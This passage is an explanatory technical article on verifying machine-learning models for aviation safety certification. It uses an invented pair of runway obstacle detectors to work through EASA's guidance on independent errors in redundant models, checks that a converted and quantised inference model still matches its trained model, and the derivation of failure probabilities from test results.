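# Verifying that a machine-learning implementation meets its safety requirements, and that redundant models fail independently

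## What has to be shown, and which terms are needed?

Aircraft, trains, cars and industrial plants depend on systems whose failure can kill people. Before such a system enters service, its developer has to convince an authority or an independent assessor that dangerous failures will be rare enough. For conventional software, the argument rests largely on traceability, which means that each piece of code is linked to a written requirement and tests confirm that the code meets it. This argument is weaker for machine learning (ML), because a model, often a neural network, gets much of its behaviour from training examples rather than from anything an engineer wrote down.

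A developer who wants to use such a model in a safety-critical system must therefore check two things. First, the model that runs on the target computer in the aircraft or car must meet its safety requirements. Second, if the design relies on a second model to catch what the first one misses, the second model must provide the gain the designers expect, which it can do only if the two tend to fail on different occasions.

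The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the European Union's aviation safety rules, addresses both duties in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA sets objectives for the applicant (the organisation that seeks approval) and lists "anticipated means of compliance" (MOC), which are ways of meeting an objective that it expects to accept. Under Objective SA-01, the applicant should carry out a safety assessment of every AI-based system. Under Anticipated MOC SA-01-9, which belongs to that objective, the applicant should verify that the implementation satisfies the requirements from the assessment, "including the independence requirements". EASA adds that where designers duplicate a function in independent items to improve reliability, the applicant should take particular care that the improvement actually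 occurs, for example "by checking that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors".

The clause sets no threshold for "uncorrelated" and specifies neither a test nor an amount of data. EASA points to two existing standards for the method, ED-79B/ARP4754B on developing aircraft systems and ARP4761 on assessing their safety. It says to use them "with adaptation", which it leaves to the applicant.

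### The runway example

In an invented example used throughout, two image models monitor the runway ahead of a landing aircraft for obstacles such as vehicles or animals. Either model can alert the crew, so the crew gets no warning only when both miss the obstacle. An encounter is one approach with an obstacle on the runway. Each model misses the obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the safety requirement allows both models to miss the same obstacle in at most 1 of every 100,000.

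If the two models miss obstacles independently, the pair misses 1 in 1,000 × 1,000, or 1 in a million, which is ten times better than the requirement. If both models always miss the same obstacles, the pair misses 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times too many, and the second model adds weight and cost without improving safety. Each model has the same miss rate in both cases, so testing the models separately cannot show which case holds.

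(Letting either model raise the alert also means more false alarms, which a real design would have to limit. The example ignores them.)

### From a hazard to a requirement on an item

A figure such as 1 in 100,000 comes from a process that aviation used long before machine learning. The principle behind it, as EASA states it, is that the more severe the effect of a failure condition, the lower its probability must be.

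The process begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the system's intended functions and ask what happens if each one stops working or works wrongly, with or without anyone noticing. They base this on the concept of operations, which describes who uses the system, where and for what. Each outcome is a failure condition, and its worst credible effect on the aircraft and the people aboard determines its severity class. The same model's failure can be more or less severe depending on how the model is used. For example, a missed obstacle is less severe if two pilots are looking out of the window and treat the detector as an aid than if the aircraft relies on the detector to land itself.

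The severity class then produces two separate demands. One is a ceiling on probability. The other is a *development assurance level* (DAL), the required rigour of development, which runs from A for the worst consequences down to E for none. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance AMC 25.1309 supplies the probabilities and ARP4754B the levels:

| Severity class | Worst effect, roughly | Ceiling on average probability per flight hour | DAL of the function |
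|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | about 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion | A |

The runway requirement limits misses per encounter and these ceilings limit failures per flight hour, so converting between them requires an estimate of how often an aircraft encounters an obstacle.

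There are two demands because software fails differently from hardware. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often. Conventional software does not wear out; it either contains a mistake or doesn't. Traditional practice, as EASA describes it, does not quantify software reliability and relies on rigorous development instead. Assessors treat any remaining development mistakes as a possible common source of failure, examine them in a "common mode analysis", and look to the system's architecture to contain them.

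EASA departs from this for machine learning. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, the applicant's performance metrics should yield a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. An ML component thus gets a development assurance level, as software does, and a measured failure rate, as hardware does. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in ML to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. Once designers have failure rates for redundant models, they will want to multiply them. This requires the models' errors to be independent, so independence has to be measured rather than treated only as good engineering practice.

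In the next step, allocation, the engineers sketch an architecture and divide the functions and the probability ceiling among its parts. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the hazard, their probabilities add, as long as they are small. If two failures have to coincide, their probabilities multiply, *provided the failures are independent*. In the runway example, the allocation requires each model to miss no more than 1 time in 1,000 and requires the pair to fail independently. The independence requirement matters most, because without it we can't infer from the two figures of 1 in 1,000 that the pair's joint miss rate is anywhere near 1 in 100,000.

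Developers assign assurance levels down the same structure. ARP4754B lets them give items a lower level than their shared function would otherwise require if the items are sufficiently independent. EASA does not yet accept such reductions within the ML part of a system, and it currently excludes ML from the two highest levels.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that very little needs to change for machine learning at system level, because the objectives of ARP4754A, the previous edition, treat components as black boxes, so standard methods can meet them whatever the component contains. EASA keeps the traditional sequence but inserts steps in which the applicant must define performance metrics, analyse what happens when the model receives data from outside its intended conditions, classify the sources of uncertainty and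 list the ways in which the ML items can fail. These analyses produce the safety requirements, including those on independence. MOC SA-01-9 then applies in the verification phase, when there is an implementation to check against those requirements. The assessment continues after approval, because EASA wants applicants to record data in service to confirm that design assumptions still hold. Independence of errors looks like an obvious assumption to check in this way.

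### The parts of the system, and what counts as a failure

An *item* is a hardware or software element with its own defined boundary and requirements. An *AI/ML constituent* is the part of a system that contains one or more models together with their pre- and post-processing. In the runway example, a constituent might contain the code that crops and rescales the camera image, the neural network, and a filter that turns detections in several successive frames into one alert.

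The network exists in two versions. The *trained model* is the network at the end of training, in the training software. The *inference model* is that network after it has been converted and optimised to run on the target computer. The two can give different outputs for the same image, so EASA has separate verification objectives for the inference model.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the range of conditions in which the AI/ML constituent is designed to work. For the runway models, these might be daylight, paved runways and a minimum visibility. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes how the ODD connects the levels of the workflow then expected from the aviation industry's draft standard for ML. Developers derive the ML constituent's ODD from the system's ODD and use it to determine the dataset. They then refine the resulting model into one or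 more item descriptions, which they implement on the target hardware.

A failure rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. A model that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 over a year of mixed weather may miss a far larger share at dusk. There is no single correct level of detail for describing these conditions in an operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies a new procedure to a collision avoidance system called PYCASX and produces a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same use.

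A *failure* is an output that breaks the safety requirement on a given input or encounter, whatever the cause. A missed obstacle counts as a failure whether the network did not detect it, dirt covered the lens or the computer had stopped.

### Redundancy and correlation

In *spatial redundancy*, two or more separate items perform the same function at the same time. A *joint failure* occurs when two or more redundant items fail on the same input or encounter. A *common cause* is one condition or defect that can make several items fail together, such as low sun in front of both cameras. Designers counter common causes with *dissimilarity*, which means deliberate differences between redundant items in data, model, sensor, software or hardware.

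*Independence of errors* means that the probability that one item fails is the same whether or not the others fail. The *error correlation*, ρ, expresses departures from it. Score each item 1 on an encounter where it fails and 0 where it does not; ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two scores. If items A and B fail with probabilities p_A and p_B, and both fail together with probability p_AB, then

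ρ = (p_AB − p_A · p_B) / √( p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B(1 − p_B) )

The numerator of ρ is the joint failure rate minus the rate expected under independence. So for two items, ρ is zero exactly when their failures are independent, and EASA is right to ask for "uncorrelated errors".

Zero correlation is equivalent to independence for two failures scored as 0 or 1, but not for errors measured on a scale. Suppose both models also estimate the distance to the obstacle, and fog makes both estimates bad, each in a random direction. The errors in metres are uncorrelated, because when one model overestimates, the other is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate. But the large errors, which are the ones that violate a safety requirement, occur together. An applicant who took MOC SA-01-9 literally and correlated the raw errors would miss this. With three or more items, every pair can be uncorrelated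 while all of them fail together more often than the product of their failure rates.

### Three meanings of independence

The word "independent" has an older life in aviation engineering, and two of its meanings there are about how people specify and build things.

*Functional independence* means that two items have different functions or requirements, so that one mistaken requirement does not end up in both. For example, one runway model might look for objects while the other judges whether the surface looks like an empty runway. *Item development independence* means that separate teams build the items differently, using separate tools, so that one team's mistake is unlikely to recur in the other's work. An auditor can establish both from documents and interviews.

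*Statistical independence of errors*, as defined above, is a property of how the items behave in operation. It has to be checked by comparing the outputs of both items on the same inputs, because no document can establish it.

Functional and development independence make statistical independence more likely, but they cannot guarantee it, because the two items still operate in the same environment. For example, two models built by separate teams with different tools and different networks will both have trouble detecting a grey crate on a wet grey concrete runway at dusk, because the image has little contrast. Giving the second model a different function doesn't solve the problem, because a runway with an almost invisible crate on it looks very much like an empty runway.

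Suppose 1 encounter in 100 is of this difficult kind, and each model misses a tenth of those and none of the others. Each model then misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, as specified. Suppose also that *within* the difficult encounters the two models' misses are unrelated, which is about the best that separate development could achieve. The pair still misses 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 obstacle in 10,000. That is ten times more than the requirement allows, even though neither team made a mistake.

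Components can also fail independently without having been developed independently. Two computers from the same production line share a design, but their electronic parts may well wear out at unrelated times, so duplicating identical hardware is a sensible defence against random breakdowns. Duplicating a model does not protect against its errors in this way, because two copies of one network, given the same image, will miss the same obstacle.

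EASA gives the check for uncorrelated errors only as an example, so an applicant could try to satisfy MOC SA-01-9 with evidence of separate teams and tools alone. That evidence would support the claim but, by the reasoning above, would not establish it.

### The status of the rules in October 2026

None of this guidance is binding law yet. EASA writes in the foreword to Issue 02 that the Concept Paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". It can still have force in a particular project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, the document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to treat an open point. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It is also a non-binding concept paper, and it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which the human may be remote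 or absent.

EASA plans to create the binding framework through a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, by turning the Concept Paper's guidance into generic rules and acceptable means of compliance. Acceptable means of compliance are not binding either. They describe one way to comply that the authority will accept, and an applicant may propose another. In the task's first product, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal has no legal force until it is adopted.

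Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to add the generic framework to the regulations of each aviation domain. This proposal seems not to have appeared by early September. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 among its recent work, but no second notice.

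The industry standard is late as well. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing one document under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. According to *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), a first public version was due in the second quarter of 2025. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the standard was still a draft as of 2 October 2026, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the supporting information and use cases for June 2027. Once published, ED-324/ARP6983 will be voluntary and will count towards approval to the extent that an authority recognises it as a means of compliance.

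It is uncertain whether the newer texts keep the sentence on spatial redundancy. EASA's announcements of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 do not mention it, and the wording of ED-324/ARP6983 is not final. An applicant who relies on MOC SA-01-9 should cite it as guidance from Issue 02 of March 2024 and compare it with the newer drafts.

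## How is the deployed model checked against its requirements?

The trained model is a set of weights and a graph of operations, usually on a workstation with powerful graphics processors. For deployment, it is converted into an inference model, which is a compiled program or a circuit on a small computer that has limited memory and does arithmetic differently. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the avionics developer Daedalean, calls it a fundamental requirement that the trained model's performance guarantees still hold for the inference model.

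They arrange the whole development as a W. The first V leads from requirements through data and training to a verified trained model, and the second V leads from that model to a verified inference model. EASA labels its objectives for the second V "IMP", for implementation. These objectives start from a written description of the trained model, and the first eleven lead to tests with the aircraft's own sensors.

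### Requirements come first

Under Objective IMP-01, the applicant writes down the requirements for the implementation. Some limit memory, processing power, latency (the time from image to output) and *worst-case execution time* (the longest the program can take on the target computer for any input). If the runway camera delivers ten images a second, the network has 100 milliseconds to process each one, and an average of 60 milliseconds is not enough if some images take 150. Other requirements cover the conversion and optimisation of the model and its expected performance on the test data. The applicant must also set tolerances for comparing the inference model's outputs with the trained model's. Several later checks depend on these tolerances, but EASA does not say how to choose them.

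Under IMP-02, the applicant validates the model description and these requirements, confirming that they are the right ones before anyone builds to them. IMP-03 requires evidence that the system engineers and safety assessors have received every derived requirement, meaning one that arises during implementation. For example, if the developers can meet the time limit only by processing every second image, the filter that turns successive detections into one alert gets half as many images. The safety assessors then have to judge whether the alert still comes early enough.

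### Freezing, converting and optimising the model

The first transformation is *freezing*. The developers remove the parts used only in training, such as the gradients for adjusting the weights, and turn the weights from variables into constants. They then convert the model into a format that the tools for the target computer can read. None of these steps should change the model's outputs.

The deployed model can differ from the trained one in practice. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes small changes that tools make when they export a model, or when they reduce the precision of some matrix multiplications on the fly to run them on an accelerator chip. Developers may get little or no information about the internal computation. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) exported two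 small helicopter networks to ONNX, an open exchange format for models. They always had to adjust the exported file before a code generator would accept it. For one network, no code generator they considered supported the central operation, so they rebuilt the model by hand in SCADE, a tool for producing avionics software.

Objective IMP-04 requires the applicant to identify every transformation made to the model after training, validate its effect on behaviour and performance, and identify the software and hardware that perform it. The simplest way to check the effect is to run the same images through the model before and after each transformation and compare the outputs. If an output changes, the developers know which transformation changed it.

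Optimisation makes the model faster or smaller. *Quantisation* stores weights and intermediate values with fewer bits, often as integers. Winograd algorithms, another of EASA's examples, rearrange the calculations in an image network so that it needs fewer multiplications. *Pruning* removes parts of the network that contribute little, but it is not on EASA's short list of allowable optimisations. In general, EASA allows an optimisation at this stage only if it leaves the model's behaviour and performance unaffected. Otherwise the applicant must take it back to the learning process, so that the verification of the trained model covers it. "Unaffected" here means within the tolerances from IMP-01, which EASA's means of compliance refers to. Without those tolerances, the rule would forbid quantisation, because using fewer bits nearly always changes the outputs a little.

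### Why the same weights can give different outputs

Under IMP-05, the applicant develops the inference model into software or hardware items with ordinary development assurance. The developers now have to settle many details that the mathematical description of a network leaves open. Valot and colleagues sort them into levels, each of which adds detail to the one before:

| Level | What the description specifies | What can differ if it stops there |
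|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical functions, on ideal numbers | Number format, and what happens when a result is out of range |
| 1 | The number format | Order of operations, approximations of functions such as the exponential |
| 2 | Every elementary operation, in order | Rounding, which depends on the processor and the compiler |
| 3 | How operations and values map onto the hardware | Nothing: outputs match to the last bit |

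An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, and ONNX does not define what should happen when a result is out of range, as with 127 + 1. The order of operations can also change the result because computers round after each one. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different mathematical libraries approximate the same function with different polynomials. Some processors can multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once instead of twice, and whether the program uses it can depend on the compiler.

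A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units working in parallel. If the order in which it combines the partial sums depends on timing, the same chip can give slightly different outputs for the same image on two runs. EASA considers its existing guidance on software, conventional chips and multicore processors broadly adequate for IMP-05, but says graphics processors and other AI accelerators will need their own guidance. It mentions "very complex interference mechanisms", which arise when parallel tasks compete for shared resources and which make the worst-case execution time hard to establish.

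The industry's draft standard seems to treat the matter differently. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a slide presentation on the seventh draft, groups graphics processors with sensors and memory as "random hardware". That category fits a chip that breaks down, but a failure rate for worn-out components won't include the effect of a working chip adding numbers in a different order.

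Ordinary software testing won't reliably find such differences either. Software engineers judge how thorough their tests are partly by structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Developers have to compare outputs to find a numerical difference.

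### How close must the copy be?

Objective IMP-06 requires this comparison in general terms. The applicant lists the properties that the model must keep and verifies that no transformation has adversely altered them. Under IMP-07, the applicant also identifies differences between the platform used for training and the one used to verify the inference model, such as different mathematical libraries, and assesses their effect. IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform.

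The most convincing result would be exact reproduction, where the trained model and the inference model give outputs that are identical to the last bit. Every test result for the trained model would then apply to the inference model. But the developers would have to work out how the training software performs each calculation and rebuild it step by step. Valot and colleagues consider that very costly, and the result would hold for only one version of the training software, which changes regularly.

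The proposed alternative is approximate reproduction, which allows the inference model's outputs to differ from the trained model's by up to a tolerance derived from the requirements. Suppose the largest permitted error is 1.0 and the trained model's largest error on the test data is 0.55. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.45, the inference model's largest error on those data cannot exceed 1.0. The engineers repeat this reasoning for every metric and keep the smallest tolerance. For a classifier, they calculate how far accuracy could fall as the tolerance grows and choose the largest tolerance that keeps accuracy acceptable. For an object detector, they shift the corners of each predicted box in the worst direction and check how many boxes still overlap enough with the true ones.

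They tested this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 samples. The strictest of eight metrics was R², which measures how much of the variation in the true values the model explains. It had to be at least 0.83 and the trained model reached 0.841, which by their formula left a tolerance of 0.008:

| Version of the weight estimator | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
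|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point, Intel server | 0.0000006 | yes |
| 32-bit floating point, Intel server | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor (NXP T1042) | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integer, Intel server | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integer, Intel server | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16), Intel server | 0.003 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16), Intel server | 0.02 | no |
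| 12-bit integer, Intel server | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer, Intel server | 0.03 | no |

None of the versions reproduced the trained model exactly. The 64-bit version came hardly any closer than the 32-bit ones, because the trained model itself uses 32-bit numbers, and an exact copy would have to repeat its rounding errors too. The number of bits alone does not decide the matter: FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but FP16 keeps 11 bits of precision and BF16 only 8. Results also vary between networks. The 14-bit integers that passed here failed for the second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, although its tolerance was nearly twice as large at 0.015. (The paper gives the largest difference in that case as 0.01, which would pass, so the authors have presumably cut the figure off rather than rounded it.)

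The tolerance of 0.008 looks too generous as a worst-case guarantee. To calculate how far the conversion could lower R², Valot and colleagues use the trained model's average error of 0.017, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. But in the worst case, the conversion pushes every output further in the direction it was already wrong, so the relevant figure is the average size of the errors, 0.053. Using it reduces the tolerance to about 0.003. The 32-bit versions still pass by a factor of several thousand, but FP16 becomes borderline.

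So running the 32-bit model on an embedded processor doesn't harm the weight estimator's performance. The implications for a runway camera are less clear, because both networks are small, the engineers switched off compiler optimisation, and they didn't use a graphics processor.

### Equal accuracy can hide different errors

Under Objective IMP-08, the applicant measures the inference model's performance on the test data and passes the result to the safety assessment, where it has to be converted into a failure probability. A single accuracy figure is not enough for that conversion, even if it exactly matches the trained model's figure.

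Suppose the test set contains 10,000 runway images. The trained model and the inference model each get 100 of them wrong, so both are 99% accurate. But they share only 60 of these errors. The conversion has corrected 40 errors and introduced 40 new ones, so 80 answers have changed between right and wrong.

This may be harmless, if the 80 images were close calls scattered over all conditions. But suppose 1,000 of the images show the runway at night, and all 40 new errors are among them, while all 40 corrected errors were in daylight:

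| Condition | Images | Errors, trained model | Errors, inference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 50 (0.6%) |
| Night | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |

The error rate at night is five times what it was. This pattern could arise if quantisation rounds away the faint contrasts that detection depends on in the dark, but happens to help in daylight.

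A tolerance derived from overall accuracy might not catch this. If the requirement allows 150 errors in 10,000, the trained model leaves room for 50 more, and a tolerance based on that margin can let through 40 new errors in any one condition. If the applicant instead sets a separate limit for night images, say 15 errors in 1,000, there is room for only 5 more, and the inference model clearly fails. The developers should therefore compare the two models image by image, sort the changed results by operating condition, and set requirements for each condition that matters. EASA provides a basis for this in IMP-12, the last objective in the series, which has the applicant confirm that the performance evaluation covers all pairs of ODD parameters, for example night combined with rain.

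Developers can also compare the two models' outputs on images outside the test set. The comparison doesn't require correct answers, so they can use as many unlabelled images as they can collect. Valot and colleagues criticise IMP-08 for relying on the test set, which may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation. Their own study also used the test set, "for the sake of simplicity".

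The changed errors also matter for redundancy. If an applicant shows that two *trained* models fail on different images and then converts both, the evidence no longer describes the models used in flight. In the example, 40 of the inference model's 100 errors are new, and nobody has compared them with the second model's errors. To show independence, an applicant should therefore test the inference models, especially if the same tool converted both.

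### Can anyone prove that two networks agree?

However many images the developers compare, the next one could be the exception. A formal proof covers all inputs in a defined range. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, state the usual criterion for an original network f and a compressed network f′:

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in the range.

Tools such as ReluDiff attempt the proof by tracking the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. Since the networks' weights are nearly equal, the difference stays small and the bounds stay tight. Calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other gives far too wide a result, because it allows one network to be at its highest output while the other is at its lowest, which may never happen for the same input. Pruning complicates the layer-by-layer comparison because the layers no longer match,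 so *SimCert* fills the gaps with dummy neurons whose output is zero.

Li and colleagues consider the criterion itself too strict, because a single input that violates it makes the proof fail. The criterion also doesn't measure how often violations occur, so a compressed network that deviates by more than ε on 0.5% of inputs fails just like one that does so on 10%. They propose certifying instead that the difference stays within ε for at least a given share of the inputs.

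The mathematics makes such certificates cautious, as a small example in *SimCert* shows. An input x is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the analysis has established that the difference between the two networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. The aim is to guarantee that this difference stays within ±0.5 for as large a share of input values as possible. Older methods use Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of possible differences, and can guarantee just 13.9%. *SimCert* uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes into account how much the differences vary, and guarantees 23.6%. With only one input, the share can also be worked out directly. The lower limit drops below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, so the difference stays within ±0.5 for at least about 78% of input values. Even the better inequality therefore certifies less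 than a third of the true share. This direct calculation isn't available for a real network with many inputs.

The general definition in *SimCert* suits image models poorly because it measures the share of inputs by volume, as if every combination of pixel values were equally likely. Nearly all such combinations look like random noise, so a certificate for 99.9% of them would be almost no evidence of how the model behaves on images of runways at dusk. The method can instead start from one reference input and find how large a neighbourhood around it still meets the criterion. This is more relevant to real conditions, but it covers only inputs close to the chosen images.

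Another line of work tries to save effort by reusing proofs. *MUC-G4* (2025) takes the logical core of a proof about the original network and checks whether it still holds for the compressed one. This works relatively well after quantisation but less well after pruning, which can disturb the similarity between individual neurons. *MUC-G4* describes its own overall performance as possibly unsatisfactory, largely because of the running time.

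EASA expects that applicants will need specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to comply with IMP-06. In its guidance on the robustness of trained models, it also says that these methods currently seem limited to local evaluations. A proof may well be possible for a network with a few numerical inputs, but for now most of the evidence for a runway-camera network will have to come from comparing outputs on many real images.

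### Noise, bad weather and real sensors

Under IMP-09, the applicant verifies the inference model's *stability*, which IMP-06 and IMP-08 don't cover. A model is stable if small fluctuations in its input, such as camera noise, don't cause large changes in its output. The tests must cover the whole ODD, including unusual combinations of conditions at its edges. It makes sense to repeat the tests after conversion, because a model with lower numerical precision can jump from one output to another where the trained model's output changed gradually.

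IMP-10 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. The test cases include snow, fog, and inputs from outside the ODD. For the trained model, EASA also recommends adversarial test cases, which are designed to disrupt the model's behaviour, but it doesn't repeat this recommendation for the inference model. An applicant would be wise to include them anyway, since an input that is harmless to the trained model may disrupt the converted one.

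Finally, under IMP-11, the applicant tests the complete AI/ML constituent against its requirements in at least two environments. In the first, the constituent runs on the target platform. These tests can reveal that the network takes too long or that the software crops images differently from the training software. In the second, the constituent runs within its subsystem, with representative interfaces and the real sensors. These tests should reveal problems such as a runway camera that supplies red and blue in the opposite order from the training images, or that overexposes a wet runway at sunset.

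IMP-11 is more important because EASA does not explicitly require the applicant to run the tests for IMP-08 to IMP-10 on the target platform. An applicant could run them on an office computer and use IMP-07 to explain how that computer differs from the training platform. The applicant would then not examine how the office computer differs from the one in the aircraft until IMP-11. A careful applicant would also run at least some of the earlier tests on the target platform.

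The verification evidence is specific to the computer the model runs on. If an applicant moves an approved model to a new inference platform, EASA expects no change in the learning objectives, but IMP-01 to IMP-07 apply again. The buyer of a finished model must still meet IMP-06 to IMP-11, even if the supplier has already verified the inference model on a target platform.

### What the draft aviation standard asks

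ED-324/ARP6983, the draft industry standard, puts a separate document, the *machine learning model description*, between the two halves of the W. It specifies every operation in the network and how the operations connect, but omits anything that concerns only training. As Valot and colleagues interpret the draft, the description must have an unambiguous meaning, and the implementation must preserve that meaning. The standard calls this *semantics preservation*. If the applicant can show it, they do not have to repeat the trained model's verification on the target.

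The draft's emphasis differs from that of EASA, whose objectives require an evaluation of the inference model in any case. The draft's approach could avoid a lot of testing, but its reliability depends on how the applicant defines "preserved". If "preserved" means only that each overall metric stays within its limit, the model with the night-time problem passes.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft also states that nobody can verify the fidelity of the implemented model one item at a time, so the applicant has to assess it after integration into the system or software. SAE International and EUROCAE hold that a deployed model is software and is either correct or incorrect. This is compatible with the model having a measured error rate, because a program can correctly implement a model that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000.

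According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA, the American aviation authority, is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than the deployed product. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them. It has already agreed on a means of compliance for one neural network, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. That function has assurance level D, which means an error would have minor consequences, so little can be inferred from it about how much evidence the FAA would want for a runway detector.

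### Comparison with AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a University of York method that is not specific to aviation. Its fifth stage covers verifying the model and its sixth covers deploying it. Developers must check the model against each of its safety requirements by testing, formal proof or both.

AMLAS has particularly strict rules for keeping verification independent of development. It requires that developers not see the verification data, because they might tune the model to those samples. For critical models, it suggests using separate teams or even separate organisations. It also gives little weight to formal results that engineers cannot relate to real conditions. A proof that a network's answer stays the same if pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how the network performs in rain.

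Neither stage requires the developers to compare the converted model with the trained one, so AMLAS has no direct counterpart to IMP-06. If the developers test the model on something other than the target system, AMLAS requires evidence that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the operational one. This requirement addresses the differences between the office computer and the aircraft more directly than the wording of IMP-07 does. But AMLAS does not provide a method or a tolerance for judging whether the test platform is representative enough.

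AMLAS gives more practical detail on deployment than EASA's implementation objectives do. The developers test the integrated system in defined operational scenarios, on the real hardware where possible, and must justify any simulation they use. They can also run the new system in the real environment while a proven one remains in control. Throughout, they log the wrong outputs they expect from the model and the wrong inputs it might receive, and they must show that the surrounding system stays safe when these occur. In the runway example, the log would include the model missing a crate at dusk, and the second model might be what keeps the system safe in that case.

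## How does a measured error rate become evidence for a safety requirement?

Tests of the deployed model produce a count, such as 3 missed obstacles in 8,000 encounters. The safety assessment needs an upper limit on how often the model will fail in service. In Anticipated MOC SA-01-2 and SA-01-6 to SA-01-8, EASA outlines how an applicant can derive this limit from the test results, and gives a nine-step example.

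### From failure modes to requirements

The applicant starts by describing what goes into the ML item, what comes out, and what conventional code does before and after it. Then comes a list of the ways in which the constituent can fail. For the runway detector, the list might look like this:

| Failure mode | What to count |
|---|---|
| No alert for an obstacle | Encounters that end without an alert |
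| Alert too late | Encounters in which the alert comes after the last safe moment to abort the landing |
| False alert | Alerts per 1,000 approaches to a clear runway |
| Frozen or missing output | Seconds per flight hour without a fresh result |

The right-hand column contains the metrics. EASA wants metrics that give an empirical probability for each failure mode relevant to the safety assessment, and many common metrics don't provide this. For example, overall accuracy counts a missed obstacle and a false alert equally. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a car's pedestrian detector, where a missed pedestrian may die but a false detection causes needless braking. The paper was written by the certification working group of DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme, with members from Airbus, Renault, the railway company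 SNCF and others.

If the model outputs a number, the applicant also has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, describes a small neural network that predicts how a helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds, to help the pilots line up with the runway. The network's average error could be low even if some predictions were dangerously wrong, so Dalla Corte measures the share of predictions whose error exceeds a safety threshold, called the *exceedance rate*. The threshold comes from the navigation accuracy required on approach, 0.3 nautical miles. Since the latitude and longitude can both be wrong at once, he divides this by √2 and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles. The exceedance rate estimates the failure probability only if exceeding the threshold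 is a failure, which he lists among his assumptions.

After choosing the metrics, the applicant converts them into a conservative estimate of each failure probability and adds a margin for the difference between errors on known data and errors in operation. The applicant then works out how post-processing changes the result. In the runway example, the filter that combines detections from successive images compensates for an occasional missed detection. The applicant also examines the inputs with the largest errors. If these cluster in one region of the ODD, the applicant may exclude that region or change the architecture. The safety requirements follow from these steps, some of which the applicant may have to repeat. If the margin is too large, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system around the model.

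MOC SA-01-2 and SA-01-7 appear to refer to the wrong objective for the performance of the inference model. Both refer to Objective IMP-06, the check on preserved properties, instead of IMP-08, the evaluation on the test data. An applicant should base the failure probability on the IMP-08 results, because a model can pass IMP-06 without anyone having counted its failures.

### How many encounters without a failure?

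Suppose the runway model handles n test encounters without missing an obstacle. Its miss rate p could still be above zero, because the model may have been lucky. If the encounters are independent, the probability of seeing no miss in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

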